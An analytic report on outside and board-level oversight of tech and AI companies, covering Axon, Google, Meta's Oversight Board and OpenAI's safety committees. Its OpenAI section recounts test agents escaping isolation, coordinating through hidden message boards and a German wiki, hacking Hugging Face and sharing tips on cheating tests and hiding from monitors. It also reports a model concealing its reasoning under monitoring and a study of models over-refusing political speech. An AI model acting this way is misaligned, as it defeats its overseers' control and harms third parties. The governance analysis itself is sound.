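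The former members continued their work without Axon. In January 2023 they published a report recommending accuracy and safety thresholds for any such drone, approval by local lawmakers, and a ban on letting a drone decide by itself to use force. They also warned that officers who see people as figures on a screen may use force more readily. They could now publish on their own schedule, but they no longer saw Axon's products early.

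The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon investor that promotes nonviolence, asked the company's shareholders to vote to stop the drone program, citing how Smith had bypassed his advisers. Axon replied that armed drones could have replaced lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it analyzed, but it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

Publicity had a different effect at Google in 2019. The signatories wanted the company to remove one council member whose appointment they found offensive. Google closed the whole council, which ended that appointment, but did not replace it with a better-chosen one. A year earlier, Google's staff had forced it out of Maven by objecting to a specific contract, which gave the company a clear way to satisfy them.

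The staff had less success in 2026. About 250 people in Google's AI divisions signed a petition that Turner organized, and several hundred employees signed the later letter to Pichai, but Google still made the Pentagon deal. The protests may have slowed it. Turner quotes New York Times reporting that some officials worried Google might back out again, partly because its researchers, including Dean, had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a rival lab, in its dispute with the Pentagon. Turner left after the deal. In October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, also resigned over military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

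A resignation from a small public board attracts attention because the company has advertised its members' judgment, while an engineer who leaves a company with thousands of other engineers depends on reporters noticing. Each can resign only once, and the company then chooses the replacement.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it ethics washing when a company advertises a commitment to ethics without acting on it. They say a company that appoints an outside board can do this by benefiting from the reputations of respected people while keeping every decision for itself, and that it may persuade lawmakers not to step in. Google's 2019 council fits much of this description. It had famous members, little time and no power, but Google closed it so quickly that nobody can know how the company would have treated its advice.

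In their resignation statement, the nine who left Axon listed decisions they believed they had influenced: the company kept face recognition off its products, withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, and supported legislation to control license plate readers. At their urging, it also set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. The nine also valued learning early what police suppliers were planning, because they could inform the public, police agencies and legislators.

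The members' list of successes is easier to believe because they gave it when they were angriest with the company, although people who have given years to a board have a reason to think the work was worthwhile. Outsiders could also check that Axon had publicly banned face recognition, and the company would not have given up a product feature for a board that existed only for show.

The defenders have a harder time explaining why Axon accepted the board's advice on features it could add later but ignored it on a project its chief executive had cared about for years. Ethics advice can still do some good under these conditions, since many harmful features have no powerful sponsor, but it will tend to fail on the few projects that have one.

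Two people who worked with the board drew a similar conclusion. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was among the nine, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project, found it "very problematic" that the public relies on companies to set up bodies to address the harms of their own products. Both objected to treating the board's work as a substitute for regulation, though neither thought it worthless. The nine had also urged legislators to act.

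The charge of ethics washing fits Axon's second body better than its first. In September 2022 the company introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, whose academics and community leaders advise on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. A year later, The Markup could find no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on the company's website. Axon would not make council members available for interviews or say directly whether they were advising on the Taser drone. The first board's reports had disappeared from the site, and the board's old web address led to Smith's letter about pausing the drone.

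## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave up some of the control that Google and Axon kept over their outside advisers. Its Oversight Board is funded through a separate trust, publishes its reasoning and can order the company to remove or restore posts. Some of its members now want AI companies to accept similar oversight.

Meta set up the board to get out of trouble. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* traces the board to the backlash after the 2016 US election, the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kate Klonick, a law professor who watched Meta build the board from inside the company, said that several other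 platforms, including TikTok, had considered boards of their own but decided that their reputations weren't bad enough to need one.

### How the board is insulated

Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* names the trustees who look after the money. The trust can't make Meta contribute more, however.

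Meta chose many of the board's first members, but the board now recruits its own, according to a founding member's essay in Just Security, *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees can remove them for breaking the board's code of conduct but not for how they vote. Aswad, Carozza and the board's other two co-chairs wrote in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that Facebook "could not fire us for decisions it did not like".

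Meta must comply with the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must reply publicly to the board's policy recommendations but can refuse them. For example, the board can order Meta to restore a breast cancer awareness photo but can only advise it to fix the software that removed the photo.

Members first ask whether Meta applied its own published rules correctly, then whether those rules respect international human rights law. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer on the board, told Frazier and Klonick that the process resembles judicial review, with Meta's rules in place of statutes.

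### The Hun Sen video

In January 2023, Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, streamed a long speech on Facebook in which he threatened his political opponents with beatings. Users reported the video, and Meta's reviewers left it up. Specialists at the company then concluded that the speech broke the rules on inciting violence but kept it online because they considered it newsworthy. A user who had reported the video appealed to the board, and Meta also referred the case to it.

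Yoshino thought Meta's position was arguable, since the threat was one clip in a long video. But the members also considered Cambodia's history of political violence, and on 29 June they ordered Meta to remove the video. Their published decision recommended suspending Hun Sen's Facebook and Instagram accounts for at least six months.

According to Yoshino, members waited anxiously, because Hun Sen could have shut down the internet or expelled Facebook from the country. Meta removed the video anyway. Cambodia's government then barred the board's members from the country. Two months after the ruling, Meta replied to the recommendations and declined to suspend the accounts.

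Meta obeyed the ruling even though doing so hurt its interests, which is good evidence that the board's binding power is real. But the ruling applied to one video that had been online for almost six months. The board's recommendation, which Meta was free to refuse, would have kept a head of government off Facebook during a national election.

### How often Meta complies

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) describes the board's record, and Platformer gives a more exact count of recommendations.

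| What the board issued | Number | What Meta did | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on posts | More than 200 | Carried them out | Board members |
| Recommendations | 317 by the fifth year | Adopted about 75%, in whole or in part | The board |
| The remaining recommendations | Roughly 80 | Declined them, or had not shown that it adopted them | Calculated from the row above |

Meta's perfect record of following the board's rulings is less impressive because Meta often agrees with them. Yoshino said many cases involve "knuckleheaded things" that any careful reviewer would have caught. In one, a Polish user posted a picture of curtains in the colors of the transgender flag with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Once members explained that the post urged transgender people to kill themselves, the violation of Meta's rules was clear.

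Yoshino thinks the recommendations have mattered more, although he had worried about binding power when he joined. After the curtains case, the board asked whether Meta was training its moderators to recognize coded attacks. Aswad and colleagues say other recommendations led Meta to create a protocol for crises such as wars and contested elections, and to tell users which rule they broke. Since early 2025, some users can complete an educational exercise instead of receiving a strike for a first minor violation.

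The 75% figure needs more caution because it combines full and partial adoption, and the board, which did the counting, has an interest in showing that Meta listens. The board's implementation committee tracks Meta's replies and publishes its assessment, so critics can check individual items. But the committee often depends on Meta for evidence, and it has used a separate category for recommendations that Meta says it has carried out without publishing proof. Shopifreaks' *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026) repeats the 75% without attributing it to the board.

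Federal agencies have a similar track record with GAO's recommendations. However, GAO can check an agency's records before it closes a recommendation, and the board has no comparable right to see Meta's records.

### What the board can see

Yoshino describes the board's view of Meta as a "keyhole", though he says nobody else outside the company sees as much. When the board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. It declined, for example, to explain how its design had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

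Facebook also misled the board about cross-check, a program that gave posts by high-profile users extra review before removal. The company had told members that the program affected only a small number of decisions. They learned that it covered millions of users from a Wall Street Journal report based on leaked documents. In a transparency report that October, the board said Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming", and the company conceded that its wording could mislead.

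The board later examined cross-check in detail and made more than 32 recommendations about it. It found that some posts by users on the program's lists stayed up for days after Meta had identified them as violations, the period when such posts spread fastest. This suggests lack of information limited the board more than lack of skill.

The problem may get worse as Meta hands more moderation to AI. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board welcomed the possible benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals, but called for more data and for Meta to be open about the results of its assessments. A biased AI moderator may make thousands of small mistakes that look harmless one at a time. A board that reads individual posts can miss the pattern unless Meta shares its data.

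### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organizations in the United States, and it loosened its rules on hateful speech. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that the company did this without the board's input.

Axon broke a written commitment when it announced the Taser drone without consulting its board. Meta did not have to consult its board, because it decides when to ask for advice on policy. The board's limited authority over policy therefore weakened oversight more than any defiance by Meta did.

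The changes also affected the board's ordinary work. Yoshino noted that the curtains post had broken Meta's rules on attacking transgender people as they stood "at the time". Because Meta can rewrite its rules, it can change the outcome of future cases without overruling the board. The board's use of human rights law reduces this risk because Meta can't amend treaties.

The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which has more than 250 members, including advocates and fact-checkers, urged the board to resign. So did a spokesperson for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of critics, who said in Fast Company's *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* (2025) that Meta had "sidelined, ignored, and marginalized" the board's members. The board stayed and criticized the changes instead. By staying, it continued to receive cases but gave up the kind of publicity from resignations that made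 Axon pause its drone.

Klonick offers some evidence that staying was worthwhile. By the board's fifth anniversary, many outside groups that had doubted it told her they had come to value it. Senior Meta staff who had once tried to kill the board had also changed their minds, partly because its members do difficult thinking for the company's policy team. That work is useful, but an overseer who does it risks becoming part of the company's staff.

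### Money until 2028

In 2024 Meta promised the board at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Quartz (2026). But in April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the funding significantly, had signaled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and had told members it might stop funding the board after that. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

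In May, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would keep the board running through 2028, but he did not give the amount. Platformer put it at $13 million, less than half the minimum for a single year under the 2024 promise. According to *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), the payment doesn't necessarily change Meta's plans to stop funding the board afterwards.

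None of these reports links the cuts to a particular ruling. Platformer connects them to the cost of Meta's AI infrastructure and its shift toward automated moderation, and Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) places them in a year of wider cuts to moderation. The new money also came two months after the board warned about the risks of Meta's replacement for fact-checking. Still, Meta could influence the board without punishing it for a ruling, because the board must soon ask Meta for more money.

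The board has looked for other clients. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that some AI companies have shown interest, but only in private. Meta would have to agree to change the legal documents that govern the board, and Meta officials hadn't said whether they would.

### The proposal to copy it

Board members have argued since at least December 2025 that AI companies should learn from their experience. They know the subject well, but they also have a stake in whether companies do so, because the board may need a new source of money by 2029.

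Yoshino and Lemos want bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. Their minimum conditions can be compared with what Meta's board has.

| Condition for an AI oversight body | Meta's board |
|---|---|
| Funding that the company can't withdraw | Yes for money already in the trust, no for future years |
| Fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause | Fixed terms, and no removal over votes |
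| Control over its own membership | Yes, after Meta chose many of the first members |
| Standards that the company can't change for convenience | Yes for human rights law, no for Meta's own rules |
| Published, reasoned decisions | Yes |
| Public replies from the company to rulings and advice | Yes |
| A remit that adapts to new problems, and a duty to act | Partly, since Meta decides when to ask for policy advice |

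Yoshino and Lemos also criticize Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose that company's directors, for its secrecy.

The founding member's essay in Just Security goes further, calling for an industry-wide fund so that no single company can deprive the overseer of money. It also calls for a mandate to anticipate harms, because a body that waits for individual cases is "structurally too slow for AI". Yoshino likewise told Frazier and Klonick that if the board were starting today, Meta would not be its only funder.

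Suzanne Nossel, another member, wrote *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* after Anthropic published the principles that guide its AI model, Claude. She praised Anthropic for writing its values down, but found that the document gave users no way to appeal. She wants users to get notice and an explanation when a decision materially affects them, and a way to contest harmful answers or unexplained refusals. If Claude declined a political question, for example, it would have to explain why and say whether a less restrictive answer was possible. Nossel admits that her board's powers are "sharply limited". In September, she wrote again about what effective oversight would require, in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026).

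The campaign grew that autumn. Julie Owono, a founding member of the board, opened a series on AI accountability with *The AI Governance Momentum* (2026). The board then published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Three weeks later, co-chair Evelyn Aswad asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's plan to let outsiders evaluate its models would produce meaningful oversight.

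### Judging posts and judging models

Oversight of this kind is expensive. At $30 million a year, five years of the board's work would cost about $750,000 for each of its first 200 decisions, if none of the cost were assigned to its policy advice. A frontier developer could easily afford such a board, but a small AI company could not.

The board also hears very few cases, at most one in 100,000 by Klonick's guess. She thinks it is misguided to criticize the board for this, because most of the cases it doesn't hear are simple errors that Meta is happy to correct. Her defense works less well for AI. A chatbot's answers are private, so the public can't notice a pattern and bring it to the board as easily as it can with posts.

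The Oversight Board's slowness is harder to excuse. Even in a case as serious as Hun Sen's, it ruled nearly six months after the speech, and a frontier AI developer can release more than one model in that time. A board could move faster if it reviewed models before release, but it would then have to understand unfinished systems on a deadline.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor who hosted the conversation with Yoshino, doubts that many people could do that well. Almost anyone can see that a post urging transgender people to kill themselves breaks the rules, but very few people have the expertise, time and resources to decide whether a company should launch an AI agent that might replace thousands of workers within days.

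Board members who judge a post can read it, and so can their critics, but members who judged a model release would depend on test results the company controls and would have to predict harms that hadn't happened yet. Cross-check shows how badly a board can go wrong when it relies on the company's description of its own systems. The stakes for the company would also be much higher, since deleting a post usually costs Meta almost nothing, while a developer that delayed a model could lose its lead over competitors. Meta's compliance with rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would obey an order to hold back a model.

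Yoshino answers that the board's structure can transfer even if its subject matter doesn't. Irrevocable funding, secure terms and published reasons would help a panel of engineers as much as a panel of lawyers. This is a good reply, but it leaves open what such a panel would do. The board's method seems best suited to the complaints Nossel describes, where a user can show what the chatbot said.

A second dispute is about whether one board could serve several companies. Yoshino says that other firms declined to join Meta's board partly because they saw it as under Meta's control, worried about confidentiality, and could read its published opinions for free. A shared board might avoid these problems if every company joined at the start, though Yoshino would not want one body to have that much power.

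The board also faces the charge of ethics washing. Yoshino did not want to become a "heat shield" for Meta, but says he has seen no sign that the board slowed regulation, including the EU's Digital Services Act. He and Lemos consider legislation necessary anyway.

Others who want more oversight of AI are first trying to solve the problem of access, which Meta's board never fully solved. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters from July to October 2026. Two concentrate on independent testing of AI systems, including one with more than 200 signatures that sets out conditions for placing evaluators inside companies. Another, from 1,386 employees of frontier developers, asks the US government to secure more time to deal with the risks. Three of the four call for shared standards.

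### Testing other companies' chatbots

In July 2026, the board published its own study of whether leading AI models restrict political speech. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described it as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta. The board's researchers asked models to produce material critical of leaders and governments in different countries. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the models refused on average 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones.

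People living under repressive governments may therefore get less help criticizing those governments, which is the kind of problem the board's members know how to judge. The averages don't show why the models refused, and one very cautious model could raise them for the whole group. The companies could explain the refusals, but they don't have to answer the board. The board could do the study without their permission because the models were already public. The same method would not work on unreleased models.

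## OpenAI: board oversight before and after the 2026 incidents

The people best placed to stop a dangerous AI model before its release usually work for the company that built it or sit on its board. OpenAI has tried several versions of this arrangement: a safety board shared with Microsoft, a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive, and later a committee of directors with the power to hold back releases.

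In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since May, but the public still doesn't know when the committee heard about those signs.

### A joint board with Microsoft

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and built OpenAI's models into its own products, so the two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board. Neither company could release a model above a certain capability level without the board's approval. Most internal councils have less power, but the board's members came from the two companies, and both stood to gain from a release.

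In late 2022 Microsoft ran a small test in India of a version of its Bing search engine that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that the joint board had not reviewed the test and did nothing to stop a wider launch once it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. It then confirmed that some results came from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test in advance but approved it later.

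Nobody told the joint board about the test, so the board couldn't refuse it. People at Microsoft may have honestly thought that a small trial in one country didn't count as a release, which is a good reason to define a board's powers by what a model could do to outsiders rather than by its launch date. Approving the test afterwards probably weakened the board too, since the next team in a hurry could expect late approval as well.

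### What the nonprofit's directors were not told

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company that sold its products, sat above the joint board. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2023, Altman held one of the six directors' seats, and the company's president and chief scientist held two more. The other three directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

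According to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, the outside directors learned of the India test by chance, when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Altman had not brought it up in the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Toner asked for proof, she found that the safety board had approved only one.

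Toner gave more examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors found out about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

On 17 November 2023, the three outside directors and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, fired Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" (quoted in The Verge) but gave no public examples. Almost all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

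The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Much of Toner's account is consistent with this. Directors who can't believe the chief executive have a safety problem whether or not any particular product is dangerous, because most of what they know comes through him. But OpenAI never published the full review, and Toner was describing a dispute she had lost, so outsiders can't settle how serious each omission was.

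Few overseers inside any company have had more formal power than these directors. But they also needed the staff and Microsoft to accept their decision, and they made that much less likely by withholding their reasons. Axon's ethics advisers had no such power, but their public explanation for resigning probably helped get the Taser drone paused.

### The committee with Altman on it, and the one without him

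In May 2024 OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors: the board's chair Bret Taylor, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five of the company's technical and policy leaders joined them, including its chief scientist and head of security. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. This was clearly self-review, since Altman was helping to judge processes he ran and would then receive the recommendations as a director.

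OpenAI had just launched its GPT-4o model. A spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, but another, unnamed representative acknowledged that OpenAI had compressed the safety review into one week. The Verge quoted both.

OpenAI rebuilt the committee in September 2024 without Altman or any other employee. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board a month earlier, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general with expertise in cybersecurity. According to heise's *OpenAI founds independent body*, the committee could stop a model's release over safety concerns and would receive regular updates on models in development. Its members had reportedly reviewed o1, then OpenAI's newest model, before it came out.

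heise pointed out that all four members also sat on OpenAI's board, which made it unclear how the committee could be independent. None of them built or managed the models, so the rebuilt committee removed the conflict of interest that Altman had brought to the first one. But as directors, they were still responsible for the success of the organization they were checking. In the three lines model, they resemble the directors to whom internal auditors report. Four people with other careers can't inspect a research lab themselves, and it is unclear whether anyone does the work of internal auditors for them.

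### Conditions from two attorneys general

In 2025 OpenAI wanted a more conventional corporate structure that would suit investors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. Both allowed it that October, with conditions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26% of a new company, OpenAI Group, and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

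Several of the conditions concerned safety:

- The committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow the release.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see the safety information that its directors receive.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' profits.
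- Within a year, the foundation needed at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must notify Delaware before making significant changes to its governance.

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item based on POLITICO's reporting, says the California agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

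These terms gave the committee's chair a right to information regardless of what the chief executive chose to mention, which Toner never had. They also involved state officials who could notice if OpenAI dismantled the committee. But the two boards could still share most of their members, and the foundation's wealth depends heavily on the value of the company it is supposed to restrain. The condition that directors ignore profits on safety questions is hard to enforce because a director who wants a launch can usually find a mission-related reason for it.

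The committee's proceedings were also confidential. Soon after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a delay until OpenAI had met certain conditions, but he cited that confidentiality in declining to say whether it ever had. Critics therefore can't challenge its reasoning as they can challenge the reasoning of Meta's Oversight Board.

Economic Security Project, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. Among other requests, it asked him to evaluate whether the foundation's governance protected enough against conflicts of interest.

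### Who saw the warnings, and what they did

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing experimental models as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some tests measured how well a model could hack. OpenAI ran these in isolated computing environments, with many of its usual safeguards switched off so that it could see the model's full ability. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without the internet, but they found a way to leave one another messages in internal software that many of the tests shared, and then a way to get online.

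The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August makes it possible to reconstruct who knew what.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No action on record |
| 27 June | On-call responders, after a security alert | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a hacking test and the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
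| 5 July | Incident responders, after the shared software crashed | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, revoked the agents' access and closed the flaws they knew about; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | Security staff, after another alert | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
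| 20 July | The same investigators | A link to the attack on Hugging Face | Contacted Hugging Face; OpenAI told the public the next day |

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue looks worst in retrospect, because the responders had already found both the message board and the agents' use of the shared software to move around OpenAI's network. OpenAI has not explained the responders' reasoning. They may have expected some hacking in a test of hacking skills, and people on call are usually reluctant to shut down a colleague's experiment.

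The restart on 7 July may matter more, because by then OpenAI knew that it had lost control of one of its systems. OpenAI says the people then leading the response did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication was important. But another internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had found it again just over a week before the restart. Within a day of the restart, agents had built a new message board and got back onto the internet.

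Most of the failure was therefore poor communication between teams, which is common in large companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, acknowledges "weaknesses" in how staff responded to early signs and passed them on. OpenAI accepted slightly more blame in the summary, where it wrote that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, than in the technical report, where it wrote that they "could have".

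OpenAI also had monitors that might have caught the agents. They read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works, and flag signs of misbehavior. The company used them on many training runs but not on these tests. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but probably generous, because OpenAI tuned the monitors after the incident to recognize this kind of behavior.

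Before OpenAI realized it was involved, Hugging Face had called in the FBI and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role a week after the breach, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. During that week agents were still out of control inside OpenAI's network, where they read 956 stored secrets, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported.

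The on-call staff evidently considered whether to end a test, and leaders of the incident response could at least take systems offline. OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident includes clarifying who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that this was not clear enough in July. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might well have ended the test on 27 June, if the alert had counted as severe enough.

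### The committee's part

The committee's power to halt releases was badly suited to this problem, because most of the damage came from an internal prototype that OpenAI was testing and never meant to release. The joint safety board had similarly missed Microsoft's trial in India, because its reviewers were waiting for a release and the test came first. The 2025 conditions also let the committee require safety measures, and it could presumably have asked for stronger monitoring of tests, though it would have needed to know that the tests were going wrong.

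This is what the public record contains about the committee at each point:

| Point in 2026 | Known role of the Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|
| Warnings in May and June | None |
| Loss of an internal system and restart of tests, 5 to 7 July | None |
| Disclosure on 21 July | OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review |
| Pause in training, summer | No record of whether the committee ordered it, approved it or heard about it afterwards |
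| Technical report on 26 August | OpenAI described the committee's general role and said the investigation had gone through its safety governance processes |
| Release of the next model, Astra, on 3 September | No published review |
| Disclosures about weakened monitoring, October | None |

The committee may have done a great deal that no one has published, or its members may have first learned about the message board from the public statement. OpenAI could settle the matter by releasing the dates when the committee was told and when it took any action.

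OpenAI has said little about board oversight of the incident. OpenAI (2026) promised on 21 July to review the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". At the end of the technical report, it described the committee as providing "independent Board-level oversight" of its safety and security. It also mentioned its Safety Advisory Group, an internal council of safety leaders that assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The shorter summary, which most people probably read, does not mention the committee.

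Overseeing the review gave the committee its own conflict of interest. The committee oversaw OpenAI's safety practices, so an honest review of why those practices failed would have to examine what the committee had been told about testing and whether it had asked enough questions. Its members were poorly placed to insist on that scrutiny. OpenAI brought in outside researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, which came after most of the warnings.

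### Did OpenAI's own rules require it to stop?

Under OpenAI's policy for dangerous models, the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In hacking, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that several safety experts thought the model had reached the policy's "critical" level. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought a plain reading of the policy pointed to "critical", but he admitted that the wording was loose. The policy refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used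 against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the threshold. Its spokesperson instead referred to the review the committee was overseeing. A month later, the company wrote that models in its new Astra class "may have cyber-critical capabilities".

An independent committee could have been very useful here because the policy's wording left room for judgment, the company had a strong commercial interest in one answer, and the committee had the standing to decide. Even a one-page ruling with reasons why the model did not meet the threshold would have shown outsiders how OpenAI interprets its own rules.

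### The pause and the launch

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all use and training of the model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that new safeguards would increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. In late August the company was still delaying Astra's release, and its largest planned training run was on hold.

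These delays were expensive, and nobody outside the company is known to have forced them, which counts in favor of OpenAI's leadership. But GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, eight days after the technical report. In a letter published the following week, Senator Richard Blumenthal noted that OpenAI itself had described the model as "less monitorable" and had found signs that it concealed its reasoning when it knew someone was monitoring it (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He called for mandatory independent audits.

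OpenAI's plan for avoiding another break-in relied heavily on reading what its models wrote as they reasoned, but it then released Astra, whose written reasoning was a poorer guide. That decision deserved a public explanation. It may have been justified if Astra is safer in other respects, or if OpenAI added monitoring of the model's actions to compensate. If OpenAI followed the California agreement as POLITICO described it, the committee reviewed Astra and heard the case for releasing it. The members' reasons for letting the release proceed would then be the best available evidence of how much their approval is worth.

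The committee may also have had fewer specialists to draw on. The Financial Times reported that in July, the month of the break-in, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed the catastrophic risks of its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Directors without their own technical staff have to rely on such a team, so even a reorganization matters to them.

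### What executives had heard

OpenAI's August account attributes the failure mainly to on-call staff and how they passed information upward. Later reporting suggests that some of the information had reached the top of the company.

On 29 September, during Altman's keynote at a developer conference, The New York Times published an investigation into internal safety warnings at OpenAI. It found that executives had brushed the warnings aside months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported in November that some employees had raised concerns about security practices even before the company launched ChatGPT.

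If these reports are right, OpenAI's new escalation rules address only part of the problem. Clearer rules help when a junior employee doesn't know whom to warn, but they do much less when a senior manager receives the warning and decides it can wait. A board committee exists to handle the second case, but it needs a direct way to hear from staff. Toner's colleagues heard about the India test because an employee happened to tell one of them after a meeting.

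Another episode shows how hard it can be for such news to get out. OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits, including tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters exposed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully address the complaint about executives. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish its own framework.

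The law made some difference to what OpenAI disclosed. US Representative Pat Ryan said the company refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the Hugging Face attack, whether it knew of similar cases. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. The European Commission received a report on the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. Nothing public shows whether OpenAI's own committee received such a report.

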